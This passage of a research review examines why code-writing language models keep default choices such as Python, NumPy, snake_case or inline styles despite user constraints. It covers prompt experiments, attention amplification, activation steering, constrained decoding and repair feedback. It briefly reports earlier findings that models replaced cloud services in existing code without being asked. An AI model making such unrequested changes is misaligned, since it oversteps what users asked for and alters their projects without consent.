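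*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) examined hard-to-read code written by humans and by models. The human examples mostly lacked comments and a consistent style, while the models' examples were unnecessarily complex and had redundant comments. Some of the models' examples also had redundant variables. Earlier work found extra variables too, so a constraint to reuse one variable would go against a tendency seen in models from different years.

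Findings on blank lines are less consistent. Wang and colleagues found that models tended to leave them out, whereas the 2026 readability study lists too many blank lines as a fault of model code. In an example from *MultiAIGCD* (2025), a dataset of human and model programs, only the human program has several blank lines in a row. The use of blank lines probably varies with the model and the task.

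Models usually write shorter code than humans do. In the comparison by Improta and colleagues, the models' functions averaged 6.6 lines in Python against 12.8 for human-written functions, 7.8 against 14.1 in Java, and 11.4 against 26.4 in C. The models' functions also branched less. *MultiAIGCD* likewise found that human programs were longer and more likely to contain several functions. A length limit may therefore be easy for a model to meet, but a request to split the code into small functions may go against its default.

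Improta and colleagues think the models leave out error handling, unusual cases and input checks. They may be right, but the models worked from a short description of each function, and such descriptions rarely mention everything the original code does. Some of the difference in length could come from missing information rather than style.

Defaults also differ between models. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) found that models solving the same task differed consistently in code length, name length and commenting. They also differed in how often they broke Java's naming convention by writing variables in snake_case. A constraint that matches one model's default can therefore conflict with another's.

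### Languages and libraries

Models show a much stronger default in their choice of programming language. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 3B. They took tasks from six benchmarks, removed any that named a programming language, and asked each model for three answers per task. Depending on the model, 90% to 97% of tasks received at least one answer in Python. They describe these figures as shares of all solutions, but their results count tasks.

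The wording of a task can weaken the default. On a benchmark whose reference solutions are in Java, both Claude models used Java more often than Python, though the prompts named neither.

A second test used five projects for which Python is a poor choice, such as a low-latency trading platform, where small delays cost money. Eight models each wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a fast language with strong protection against memory errors. Five models wrote the trading platform in Python every time.

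The researchers also asked the models, in separate sessions, to rank the best languages for these projects. In 33 of 40 cases (83%), the language a model used most wasn't its top recommendation. Some models didn't recommend Python for a project but wrote it in Python anyway. Lack of knowledge can't explain this, since the models could name an alternative. However, the two requests differ, and a programmer might recommend C++ for a finished trading platform but still write a first sketch in Python.

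*WildCode Revisited* (2025) found the same preference in real ChatGPT conversations. When the user's first request named no language, Python was the strong default. Users often asked for a different language later.

The evidence on libraries is less clear. Twist and colleagues gave the models 525 Python tasks that required an external library but didn't say which. Models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution doesn't use it. That doesn't prove NumPy was unnecessary, because a task may have several good solutions. Models also used pandas, an established library for data tables, on 58% of tasks and never used Polars, a newer alternative.

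The models favoured a few popular libraries, but the total number they used was normal for this set of tasks. Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries, and the reference solutions for the same tasks use 34. The researchers also call the models' choices narrow because of this count, but the comparison doesn't support that.

Coding agents have defaults too. For *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) sent Anthropic's coding agent requests that named no tool, such as "i need a database, what should i use", in four new projects. The agent ran on three Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026. It made a clear main choice in 2,073 of 2,430 responses. Among those choices, it picked GitHub Actions 94% of the time for automated testing and deployment, and Stripe 91% of the time for payments. In 252 responses the agent wrote its own solution instead of choosing an existing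 tool, and it always did so for user login in the Python project.

These choices depended more on the project than on the wording of the request. For hosting, the agent always chose Vercel for JavaScript projects and chose Railway for the Python project in 82% of cases. Across five phrasings of the same request, the choices were 76% stable on average.

By contrast, *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) reports that coding agents used 3,988 different external libraries in 26,760 changes they proposed to existing projects. However, the changes came from 1,832 projects, and only 1.3% of the changes added a library that the project didn't already list as a dependency. Most of the variety probably reflects what the projects already used. This suggests that agents adapt to existing code, but doesn't show that they would choose a wide range of libraries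 in an empty project.

### Where defaults come from

Twist and colleagues doubt that models prefer Python entirely because they repeat whatever is most common in their training data. Python first had the most contributors on GitHub in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub should contain a more balanced mix of languages. They suggest that developers included extra Python in the training data or encouraged its use in later training.

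This argument isn't conclusive, because a model continues a particular prompt rather than drawing at random from GitHub. A request for a short function with an explanation resembles a tutorial, and Python may be far more common in tutorials than in code generally.

Some of the choices Ong and Vikati recorded are hard to explain by frequency in the training data alone. Redux is a long-established library for managing the state of a web application and presumably appears in much more public code than its newer rival Zustand. Yet the agent chose Zustand in 57 of 88 cases and never chose Redux, although it mentioned Redux 23 times. Instruction tuning may have favoured newer tools, or the agent may have chosen Zustand because it suited these projects. Ong and Vikati say they can't separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data.

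Reinforcement learning could also strengthen a default without anyone intending it. If code in a familiar style passes its tests slightly more often, a reward for passing tests will make that style more common. None of these studies compares the same model before and after each stage of training, so their results don't show which of the possible causes is responsible. Counting styles in recent public code won't identify the cause either, because models wrote some of that code.

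### Defaults and instructions

How often a model uses a default doesn't show how easily an instruction can change it. Two models might both write snake_case in 95% of their Python code when no style is specified, but one might switch to camelCase whenever the user asks while the other ignores half of such requests. A study that leaves the choice open would give both models the same score.

Existing code can change what a model writes. Xu and colleagues compared the words in models' Python solutions with those in human solutions, on a scale where 1 means the same mix of words. GPT-4.1 scored 0.25 when it started from the problem description and 0.50 when it revised the human solution. Llama 4 Maverick went from 0.23 to 0.85. The measure covers the whole program, so it doesn't show how much of the change was in naming or style.

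However, models don't always keep what is already in the code. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models replaced the cloud services in existing code without being asked.

Wang and colleagues ran a small test of explicit instructions on 20 tasks with one of the DeepSeek-Coder models. All four prompts asked for readable, simple and robust code, and two also warned against too many intermediate variables. Only the prompt that put this warning before the function made the code more concise; putting it inside the function's description did not help.

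## Prompt experiments on why defaults override instructions

Models may break constraints because an instruction makes their default less likely without ruling it out. Researchers test this explanation by keeping the task the same and changing the prompt, for example by adding a ban, rewording it, or supplying code that violates it. The results partly support the explanation, but some failures that seem to come from a default have other plausible causes.

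### How a default can survive an instruction

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability based on the prompt and what it has written so far, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose a Python program needs a variable for a list of items, and the model has just written `item`. It can continue with `_list` for snake_case or `List` for camelCase. Most Python code uses snake_case, so training has made `_list` much more likely. A request for camelCase makes `List` more likely than it was, but the learned preference still influences the choice.

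How much the request achieves depends on the strength of that preference. If p is the default's probability without the request, its odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose the request divides those odds by 100, which gives a new probability p′:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{100}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Default's probability without the request | With the request |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 95% | 16% |
| 99% | 50% |

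The same request nearly eliminates a weak default but leaves a very strong one in place half the time.

A program also gives the model many chances to break a constraint. If a program contains 40 new names and each has a 99% chance of being in camelCase, all 40 comply in about 67% of programs (0.99⁴⁰). At 95% per name, only 13% of programs would comply fully. For 95% of programs to comply fully, the model would need to get about 99.87% of names right.

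This calculation treats the names as independent, but each name becomes part of the text that the model continues. A snake_case name makes later snake_case names more likely, and a camelCase name makes them less likely. In the extreme case where every name copies the style of the first, 99% of programs would comply fully and the other 1% would get all 40 names wrong. This copying can therefore raise the full-compliance rate, but it does harm when the prompt already contains code in the wrong style.

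### Measuring the strength of a default

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the competition between default and instruction on one-word answers. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, and 2,500 prompts with an obvious answer, such as "The capital of France is". Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the obvious word, then told it not to use that word and drew 16 answers to each prompt. In the paper's revised version, which reran every experiment after correcting errors, violations rose with the word's original probability:

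| Word's probability without the ban | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | 5% |
| 20–40% | 14% |
| 40–60% | 21% |
| 60–80% | 22% |
| 80% or more | 44% |

The trend holds on average, but individual prompts vary widely. Among the failures, where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, the ban had clearly lowered the forbidden word's probability in 40% of prompts, but not enough. It had made little difference in 33% and had made the word more likely in the other 27%. Among the successes, it had made the word more likely in only 13%. Naming a word can therefore make a model more likely to use it, but this explains only a minority of the failures.

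These rates probably overstate the problem for code. A model that must name the capital of France in one word without using "Paris" has no correct answer, but a programmer can usually replace a banned construct with another.

In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tested the role of defaults in coding agents. They gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each. To find the defaults, they ran tasks on nine models without giving them the rule. They counted a rule as opposing the default if at least five of the nine models tended to do something other than what it required. They labeled 287 of the 642 rules in their collection this way. The other labels came from earlier annotation or had no clearly recorded source.

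All 12 models scored lower on default-opposing rules than they did overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. This understates the effect, because default-opposing rules account for 52% of the verdicts in the overall score. The average gap roughly doubles when default-opposing rules are compared with only the remaining rules, with models scoring about 72% on the former and 84% on the latter.

A judge model contributed to about 87% of the verdicts, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample. However, the judge alone is unlikely to explain the effect, because the gap between the overall score and the score on rules that oppose defaults was larger, at 13.1 points, among verdicts that came only from fixed checks. Many of the rules concern the agent's reports or working steps, so the exact size of the gap may not apply to naming or syntax.

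### Existing code and written rules

Code that is already in a project can outweigh a model's default. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave four coding agents a small Python web application and asked them to add a function that returns a task. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. The researchers studied six choices where both options pass the tests, such as returning the task's ID as a number or as a string:

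```python
return {"id": task.id}          # the default
return {"id": str(task.id)}     # the alternative
```

With no similar code in the project, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 trials. When all the existing functions used the other option, the agents followed the existing code, also in 359 of 360 trials. This doesn't isolate the effect of the existing code, because the prompt told the agents to follow the project's conventions, and they may have been obeying that instruction.

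Earlier code influenced the agents more when it closely resembled what they were writing, so they were not just copying the most frequent pattern. When three files handling tasks, the kind of data the agents were working on, used the non-default option, 96% of new functions used it too. When the three files handled projects, a related kind of data, only 4% did. With Sonnet 4.6, one camelCase example in the file that lists tasks led to camelCase in 11 of 15 trials, while two examples in other task files had no effect.

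For two of the six choices, the researchers then asked two of the agents for an option that none of the existing code used. For IDs, this option also went against the agent's default.

| Guidance in the prompt | Working functions with the requested option |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The written rule named the option and gave it precedence over existing code. The example only showed the option, so an agent could treat it as one of several patterns. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, while Sonnet 4.6 never followed it for IDs and followed it in 8 of 15 trials for the other choice. In four open-source projects, a rule in an instruction file, which the agent reads automatically, raised the success rate from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

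These defaults were almost perfectly consistent, but one clear sentence overrode them. The agents used much stronger models than Rana's, and the rule specified which instruction had priority. It also governed a single decision in a short function, whereas a naming convention applies to every name in a program.

### Default-opposing constraints in complete programs

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, by Hanzhang Tang of Tencent, tested whether the wording of constraints affects compliance. Its main experiment had 12 programming tasks with six constraints each. Tang labelled two of each task's constraints in advance as opposing the model's likely default. In each run, one model designed the program, a second wrote it and a third reviewed it. Seven combinations of models each tried every task with three wordings of the constraints, and 247 of the 252 runs finished.

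The longest wording used full sentences and averaged 428 characters. The shortest reduced the constraints to tags such as "[Y]CSS MODULES" and averaged 122 characters. Compliance was 97.0% with full sentences, 97.2% with tags and 96.3% with a compact wording in between. The difference between full sentences and tags had a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.6 to +2.1 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely. However, all three wordings named the same technologies, so the experiment doesn't show whether a different explanation or a positively phrased request would help.

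The kind of constraint mattered more. Tang reports compliance of 99.8% for ordinary constraints and 90.5% for default-opposing ones. The paper's final failure counts imply 99.9% and 90.7%, a trivial difference. But a breakdown of the failures shows that the gap comes mostly from two of the 24 default-opposing constraints. The table also includes a smaller experiment, described below, in which Claude Opus faced eight further bans:

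| Experiment | Constraint | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Style the page with CSS Modules | 17 of 21 |
| Main | No inline styles | 19 of 21 |
| Main | The other 22 default-opposing constraints | About 10 of 452 |
| Main | The 48 ordinary constraints | 1 of 988 |
| Extra | No `urllib` | 9 of 9 |
| Extra | Seven other bans | 0 of 63 |

Without the two styling constraints, compliance with default-opposing constraints would be about 98%.

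**Contradictory constraints.** Both styling constraints come from tasks that use React, a JavaScript library for building web pages. An inline style sits inside the page element, while CSS Modules keep styles in a separate file that the program imports:

```jsx
// Inline style
<div style={{ color: "red" }}>Late</div>

// CSS Modules
import styles from "./Board.module.css";
<div className={styles.late}>Late</div>
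```

The task that required CSS Modules also required the whole program to be in one file. Tang acknowledges that the two constraints are incompatible, but attributes only five failures to the conflict and counts another 17 as default bias. That makes 22 failures of one constraint in 21 runs, so the division can't be quite right.

The conflict was also present in every run of that task. Every program met the output-format constraint, so the models always kept to one file, and they usually gave up CSS Modules. That is a reasonable way to resolve the contradiction, and it could explain all the failures of the CSS Modules constraint. Repeating the task without the single-file requirement would show how much of the failure rate comes from the default.

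The ban on inline styles may also have had a practical problem. It seems to belong to the task of building a virtual scroll list, which draws only the rows visible on the screen. Programmers commonly position each row with an inline style because the program calculates the position while running. Other solutions exist, but the default of using inline styles has an advantage for this task.

Tang classified a failure as default bias only if the constraint concerned styling, and counted other failures on constraints that opposed a default as conflicts. This rule almost guarantees Tang's result that styling dominates default bias, so the categories can't show whether default bias is specific to styling.

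The first automatic scoring found 73 failures, but more than a third of these were false, and corrections reduced the number to 47. Among other errors, the scorer had counted a banned word in a comment as a use of the banned tool and had confused variable names with module names. The review covered all 67 failures that remained after a first correction but only 30 of the answers that had passed, so it was less likely to find violations that the scorer had missed.

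The extra experiment tested eight bans outside styling, with nine runs each. Tang writes that six bans never failed, but the results by task show seven, including bans on the `logging` library and on f-strings, Python's usual way of inserting values into text. With only nine runs, a ban with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 28%.

The ban on `urllib`, a Python library for working with web addresses, failed every time. The constraint told the model to use a raw socket, a basic network connection, instead. The model did use a socket to fetch the page, but it called `urllib.parse` to split the address into its parts:

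```python
from urllib.parse import urlparse   # breaks the ban
host = urlparse(address).hostname
```

The model may have followed its default in part of the program. Tang also suggests that the ban was too broad, and the suggested replacement supports that explanation. A socket can replace the part of `urllib` that fetches pages, but not the part that splits addresses, so the model may have treated the ban as covering only fetching.

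A prompt can remove this kind of doubt by stating what the ban covers. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tests models on a game where players describe a word without using certain others, and its prompt explicitly bans words with the same root too. A ban on "all of `urllib`, including `urllib.parse`" would be equally clear. If the model still used the module, that would be much better evidence that a default had overridden the instruction.

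### Banning techniques one at a time

An older experiment created constraints from what a model had just written. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, call the method denial prompting. GPT-4 solves a programming problem and then lists the techniques in its solution, such as a `for` loop or recursion. The researchers ban one of these at random and ask GPT-4 to solve the problem again. They repeat this up to five times, keeping all earlier bans in each new prompt.

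Lu and colleagues applied the method to 199 easy Codeforces problems, then tested several models on the resulting lists of bans. The results for GPT-4, in a version from November 2023, were:

| Banned techniques | Avoided all of them | Expected if every ban had the same, independent chance | Correct and compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 16.2% |
| 1 | 75.4% | 75.4% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 46.0% | 56.9% | 3.6% |
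| 3 | 33.0% | 42.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 26.1% | 32.3% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 14.4% | 24.4% | 0.0% |

The third column multiplies the success rate for one ban by itself. Actual compliance fell faster, so the later bans were harder to follow or the bans interfered with one another. Both are likely because each ban takes away part of the solution that the model preferred under the earlier ones. For example, after a ban on `for` loops, GPT-4 may turn to a `while` loop, which the next ban may also rule out.

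In SWE-IF, where the constraints are largely unrelated, adding more of them barely lowered compliance with each one.

The decline in Lu and colleagues' results may have causes other than defaults. Even without bans, GPT-4 solved only 16% of the problems, so it would struggle to find the unusual solutions that bans require. Some combinations of bans may leave few workable approaches, since it is hard to process a list without loops, conditions or recursion. The human programmers' score for correct and compliant solutions also fell steeply as bans were added, which suggests that the tasks themselves became much harder.

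GPT-4 also detected the techniques in the answers. In a pilot it found 94% of those that a human programmer identified, but the pilot figure doesn't measure how often it reported techniques that weren't there. If it wrongly reported a banned technique, that would count as a violation, and longer lists of bans make this error more likely. The final row also covers only 97 problems, because GPT-4 ran out of new techniques to ban on the others.

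The percentages describe a model that is now three years old, but the general pattern persisted in the models that Gunnu and colleagues tested in 2025. Compliance tended to fall as instructions accumulated, although reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, consistently did better than other models.

### Missing knowledge and borrowed syntax

A model may also fall back on a familiar pattern because it hasn't learned the alternative. *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Cangjie, a language released in 2024 for apps on the HarmonyOS operating system. Little public Cangjie code exists, so the models had been trained on few examples. The researchers translated 248 Python tasks and gave them to six large models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.

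Without help, GPT-5 solved 4.8% of the tasks, and only one of the other models solved more than 3%. In 84% of the failures, the main error was syntax from another language. For example, Cangjie requires parentheses around the condition of an `if` statement, but models wrote `if x > 0:` as in Python.

The researchers then added a 2,146-token reference on Cangjie's syntax to the prompt, and GPT-5's success rate rose to 50.4%. Across all six models, the share of answers that failed because of borrowed syntax fell from about 80% to 19%. A list of rules should have helped much less if the models had known the correct syntax but preferred another, so most of these failures came from missing knowledge.

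Retrieved examples of real Cangjie code helped less than the written rules: GPT-5 solved 33.9% of the tasks with the examples. Agents in *Precedent or Intent?* also did better with a written rule than with an example. But the retrieved code was often irrelevant to the task, so the comparison isn't a fair test of rules against examples in general.

But knowledge doesn't explain everything. When the prompt also included a correct Python solution to translate, GPT-5's success rate on the shorter tasks fell from 64.0% to 44.5%, even though the syntax reference was still there. The Python code seems to have led it to use patterns that Cangjie doesn't allow. Three other models did worse by smaller amounts, and two did better. Each model gave only one answer per task, so the small differences may be due to chance.

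Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-5's decline as a syntax problem because fewer of its programs compiled, but the errors across all six models point more towards function names. Adding the Python solution barely changed the number of failures from borrowed syntax, which fell from about 280 to 270. Failures from functions that don't exist in Cangjie, or that the model called incorrectly, rose from about 330 to 420. The models apparently used the reference for grammar but took names from the Python code.

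The effect also depended on the model's setup. When GPT-5 ran as an agent that could compile and revise its code, the Python solution raised its success rate from 66.9% to 77.0%.

Missing knowledge is a less convincing explanation for Tang's results, because CSS Modules are a standard technique and some of the models' programs did use them. It is a more plausible explanation for failures with new libraries, or with rules that exist only within one company.

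### Prohibitions and overlooked rules

Tang suggests that models follow "use X" more easily than "do not use Y", because a ban requires a model to suppress a solution it has already begun to favour, but the study didn't test this. Huang and colleagues found a small difference in the opposite direction. Models broke rules that forbid something or set an upper limit 20.8% of the time, compared with 23.8% for rules that require something or set a minimum.

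That comparison involves different rules, and the required actions may have been harder. A better test would phrase the same constraint both ways. For example, `pathlib` and `os.path` both handle file paths in Python, so the test could compare "do not use `pathlib`" with "use `os.path`". Rana's results suggest that leaving out the forbidden name would prevent some failures, but Rana didn't test alternative phrasings, and a precise ban on a library has to name it.

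A model can also fail because it overlooks a rule. *ContextCov* (2026), which turns project instructions into automatic checks, distinguishes omission, where the model doesn't take the rule into account, from override, where it favors common code patterns or finishing the task quickly over the rule. Both can produce the same code, so the code alone may not show which one happened.

Some of Tang's other results are evidence against omission in short tasks. In 48 runs with Claude Opus, compliance was 94.4% whether the model writing the program saw the original constraints or only a design document based on them. Repeating the constraints made no difference, so the model probably hadn't lost track of them. However, reviewing models did overlook violations. In the main experiment, they were more lenient than the automatic scorer in 29 cases and stricter in 11. Omission may be more common in large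 projects, where an agent reads many files and dozens of rules before it writes any code.

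## Experiments that change a model's attention, decoding, feedback or training

Changing how a model works can help show whether it overlooked a constraint or followed its default despite the constraint. If models overlook constraints, giving the prompt more influence should reduce violations. If a default outweighs the constraint, blocking the default should help, provided the model can write the program another way. Telling a model which constraint it broke tests whether it was able to comply, and further training tests whether the balance between defaults and instructions can change permanently.

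### Attention to the prompt

A language model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. In *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, Tian and Zhang (2024) measured how five code models divided their attention between the prompt and the code they had already written. The prompt's share fell as the code grew. Tian and Zhang suspect that this decline causes errors, because each new token depends more on recent code and less on the request.

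Some decline is unavoidable, since the code gets longer while the prompt stays the same length. Wrong answers were also longer than correct ones, by roughly 40% or more at each of three difficulty levels. But tasks within a level still vary in difficulty, and the harder ones may need more code.

The method they propose is a better test because it increases the prompt's influence directly. At each step, the model scores every possible next token twice, once with the whole prompt and once with a chosen part of it masked. The difference between the two scores measures how much that part favours each token, and the method multiplies this difference by a factor ω:

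$$\text{new score} = s_{\text{masked}} + \omega\,(s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{masked}})$$

Setting ω to 1 changes nothing, and 1.25 worked well in all of the paper's tests. In the earlier camelCase example, the request divided the odds of snake_case, the default, by 100, which lowered its probability from 99% to about 50%. If the method masks only that request and sets ω to 1.25, the request divides the odds by about 316 (100^1.25), and the probability falls to 24%.

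Tian and Zhang tested the method on six models, all from 2024 or earlier. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B gained the most, with its pass@1 on the 164 problems of Chen and colleagues rising from 75.6% to 88.5%. On average, the method added 11.7 percentage points on the longest third of the prompts but only 1.1 on the shortest third. This fits the idea that models overlook parts of long prompts, although the models already solved 74.3% of the tasks with short prompts and so had less room to improve on those.

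In the main results, the method ran only after an answer had failed a test, so it could not make correct answers wrong. When the method had no access to tests, the average gain on the same 164 problems was 4.7 points instead of about 7.4.

These results concern correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about constraints, but they suggest that emphasising only the constraint may not work well. Amplifying the whole task description raised pass@1 by 5.5 points, while amplifying only the words that human programmers considered important raised it by 3.7. Tian and Zhang think a narrow selection may draw the model's attention away from other parts of the prompt at steps where it needs them.

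### Signals inside the model

A model may also represent a constraint internally and still break it. Researchers look for these representations with a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes for each token at each layer). *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) used a probe to predict how many required keywords a text already contained, and concluded that models may represent this count internally.

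*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used a cooking task. Before the model wrote anything, the best probe predicted with 83.8% accuracy which of five ingredients it would avoid, only 6.4 points above the baseline. Asking the model directly gave better predictions, at 87.8%. The model therefore had information about its own behaviour that the probes missed. A weak probe result is thus poor evidence that a model no longer has information about a constraint.

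An experiment on code changed the hidden states instead of only reading them. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, studied five pairs of options, including Python and C++, and PyTorch and TensorFlow (two machine-learning libraries). For each pair, they averaged a model's hidden states over prompts for one option and subtracted the average for the other. They then added this difference to the hidden states while the model wrote code:

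$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\,(\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{opposite}})$$

Here h is the original hidden state, the two μ terms are the averages, and α sets the strength of the push.

When the prompt left the choice open, all three open models in the study had clear defaults, such as Python and NumPy. Adding the difference shifted their choices substantially, and for CodeGemma-7B it often determined the choice almost completely. It frequently changed the choice even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other option. Common options were easier to induce than rare ones such as CuPy, a NumPy-like library for graphics processors. Adding too much of the difference made the code repetitive or incomplete.

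These results support the idea that models have a measurable internal preference for certain libraries, which competes with the instruction. However, Rahman and colleagues showed only that strong enough artificial steering can override an instruction. The model's ordinary default may be weaker or work differently. A more direct test would take prompts where the model ignores a requested library, steer it towards that library and count how many violations disappear.

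### Blocking forbidden tokens

Constrained decoding prevents a model from choosing tokens that would break a rule. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, applied it to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which every value has a type, such as number or string. It works as follows:

1. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the decoder picks one.
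2. A checker determines whether the program so far, with this token added, could still become a valid program.
3. If it could not, the decoder sets the token's probability to zero and picks another.
4. If it could, the decoder adds the token and returns to the first step. It lets the program end only when the whole program is valid.

Their example stops in the middle of a function call:

```typescript
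const num = Number(text);
return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

`parseInt` takes a string, but `num` is a number. CodeLlama 34B, an open model from 2023, continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatically correct but has the wrong type. The checker rejected that continuation, searched for operations that turn a number into a string, and found `.toString()`, which the model then generated.

An ordinary compiler can't guide decoding because it checks finished programs and can't determine whether an unfinished one can still become valid. Earlier constrained decoders checked only grammar, but Mündler and colleagues found that only 6% of compilation errors in TypeScript were syntax errors, while the other 94% were type errors. Their method, which also checks types, cut compilation errors by more than half.

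The same procedure could guarantee many constraints on form, because a violation often becomes certain at a particular token. To ban `while` loops, the checker would reject the keyword. To limit variables, it would keep a list of existing names and reject an assignment to a new one. To enforce camelCase, it could reject underscores in new names, although that would allow `itemlist` as well as `itemList`. Like static checks, it couldn't guarantee vague requirements such as readability.

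*Don't Say It!* uses a word-guessing game to test how much blocking forbidden words during decoding adds to an instruction to avoid them. Google's small Gemma 3 4B model avoided all the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't mention the ban, and in 91.2% when it did. Two forms of constrained decoding raised that rate to 98.5% and 96.4%.

**Complexity targets.** Constrained decoding can't enforce a limit on running time in the same way, because early tokens rarely settle how fast a program will be. Suppose the limit is O(n) and the model has written:

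```python
for a in items:
    for b in
```

If the next word is `items`, the program may take O(n²) time, but it can still be O(n) if the model writes `range(3)` instead, because the inner loop then always runs three times. Even after `items`, a `break` at the end of the inner loop's first pass would keep the total at O(n). Almost any unfinished program has some fast continuation, so there would rarely be grounds for the checker to reject a token before the program is complete. Checking the complete program would have the same problems as the static checks for efficiency described earlier.

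A checker that rejects valid programs can make a model's code less likely to be correct. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) retested type-constrained decoding on the six models from the original study. On TypeScript versions of Chen and colleagues' problems, at the lowest randomness setting, the share of tasks solved was 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points lower with constrained decoding than with ordinary decoding, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-32B had the largest drop, from 82.3% to 72.3%.

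Mündler and colleagues had reported that constrained decoding improved correctness by a relative 3.5% to 5.5% for writing and translating code, so the effect must depend on details of the set-up. The retest ran each task ten times and counted an answer as a failure if it took more than 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens. Constrained decoding hit these limits in several percent of cases for most models, while ordinary decoding almost never did.

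The checker supports only part of TypeScript. It rejects calls to functions defined later in the program, which TypeScript allows. In one task, the smallest model's usual solution called a helper named `isPalindrome` before defining it. Under constrained decoding, the model wrote `is`, the checker blocked the rest of the name, and the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. The checker rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 programs by this model that the TypeScript compiler accepted.

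Biagiola and colleagues then tested a checker that accepts every valid program in TOML, a simple format for configuration files. Constrained decoding now improved correctness by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they removed features from the checker, correctness fell by as much as 97%.

Blocking a default can therefore guarantee compliance without producing a good alternative. In the palindrome example, the model had organised the program around a helper function before the checker intervened. A ban on recursion could cause the same problem if the decoder blocked the function's name only when the model was already partway through a recursive solution. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) similarly criticises constrained decoding for excluding badly typed programs without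 teaching the model the type system.

### Telling the model what it broke

Feedback lets the model rewrite the whole program instead of replacing one token. In *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following*, a model whose code failed a check received the original task, its previous code and the constraint it had broken, and could retry up to four times.

| Round | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
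|---|---|---|
| First answer | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| After 1 repair | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| After 2 repairs | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| After 3 repairs | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| After 4 repairs | 83.4% | 78.6% |

Claude eventually repaired 55% of its failures and GPT-4o 44%, but each model repaired only about 22% in the first round. If the models had merely overlooked the constraints, naming the broken one should have fixed most failures immediately. Seeing the previous code may have led the models to repeat the same pattern, and some of the checks may have been wrong.

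The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback. Only failed tasks got another attempt, so the score could hardly fall, and a second attempt without any explanation would probably have fixed some of them. The score also measures only whether the code satisfies the constraints, so a repair that satisfied the constraint but broke the program would count as a success.

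**Checks built from project rules.** *ContextCov* applies feedback to coding agents. It starts from a policy file, a file such as AGENTS.md that gives agents standing rules for a project. One language model rewrites each rule as a self-contained statement, and a coding agent then writes a program to check it. For example, Microsoft's VS Code project asks programmers to leave out unnecessary parentheses:

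```typescript
watcher.onDidChange((event) => { update(event); });   // breaks the rule
watcher.onDidChange(event => { update(event); });     // complies
```

A check finds the parentheses in the syntax tree and reports the line and the rule to the agent, which can then correct the code. Other checks block forbidden commands before they run, or examine which parts of the project import each other. A judge model checks rules that require understanding the code's purpose.

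The evaluation used GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, on 300 tasks from 12 Python projects. The projects had no policy files of their own, so a language model compiled them from existing documentation and settings. The agent always received the policy file. In two of the three versions it also got up to five rounds of feedback, either from the checks or from a critic model, Claude Opus 4.5:

| Feedback | No violations | Task solved | Both |
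|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% | 36.7% |
| Critic model | 50.3% | 52.3% | 28.3% |
| Automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% | 52.0% |

With the automatic checks, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed without feedback and failed 9 that it had solved, a net gain of 13. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, since the critic's feedback also allowed revisions but didn't raise the number of solved tasks. The checks increased the average time per task from 328 to 422 seconds.

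The compliance figures are less certain because the checks that guided the agent also scored its final code. Human annotators confirmed only 82.8% of 384 violations that the checks had found in existing code, so the agent may have received credit for obeying some rules that the checks applied incorrectly.

The critic's compliance rate is doubtful for another reason. *ContextCov* reports 151 clean answers and an average of 1.01 violations both for the checks on this version and for the critic's own verdicts. One pair of figures may be an accidental copy of the other, so the apparent harm from the critic needs confirmation.

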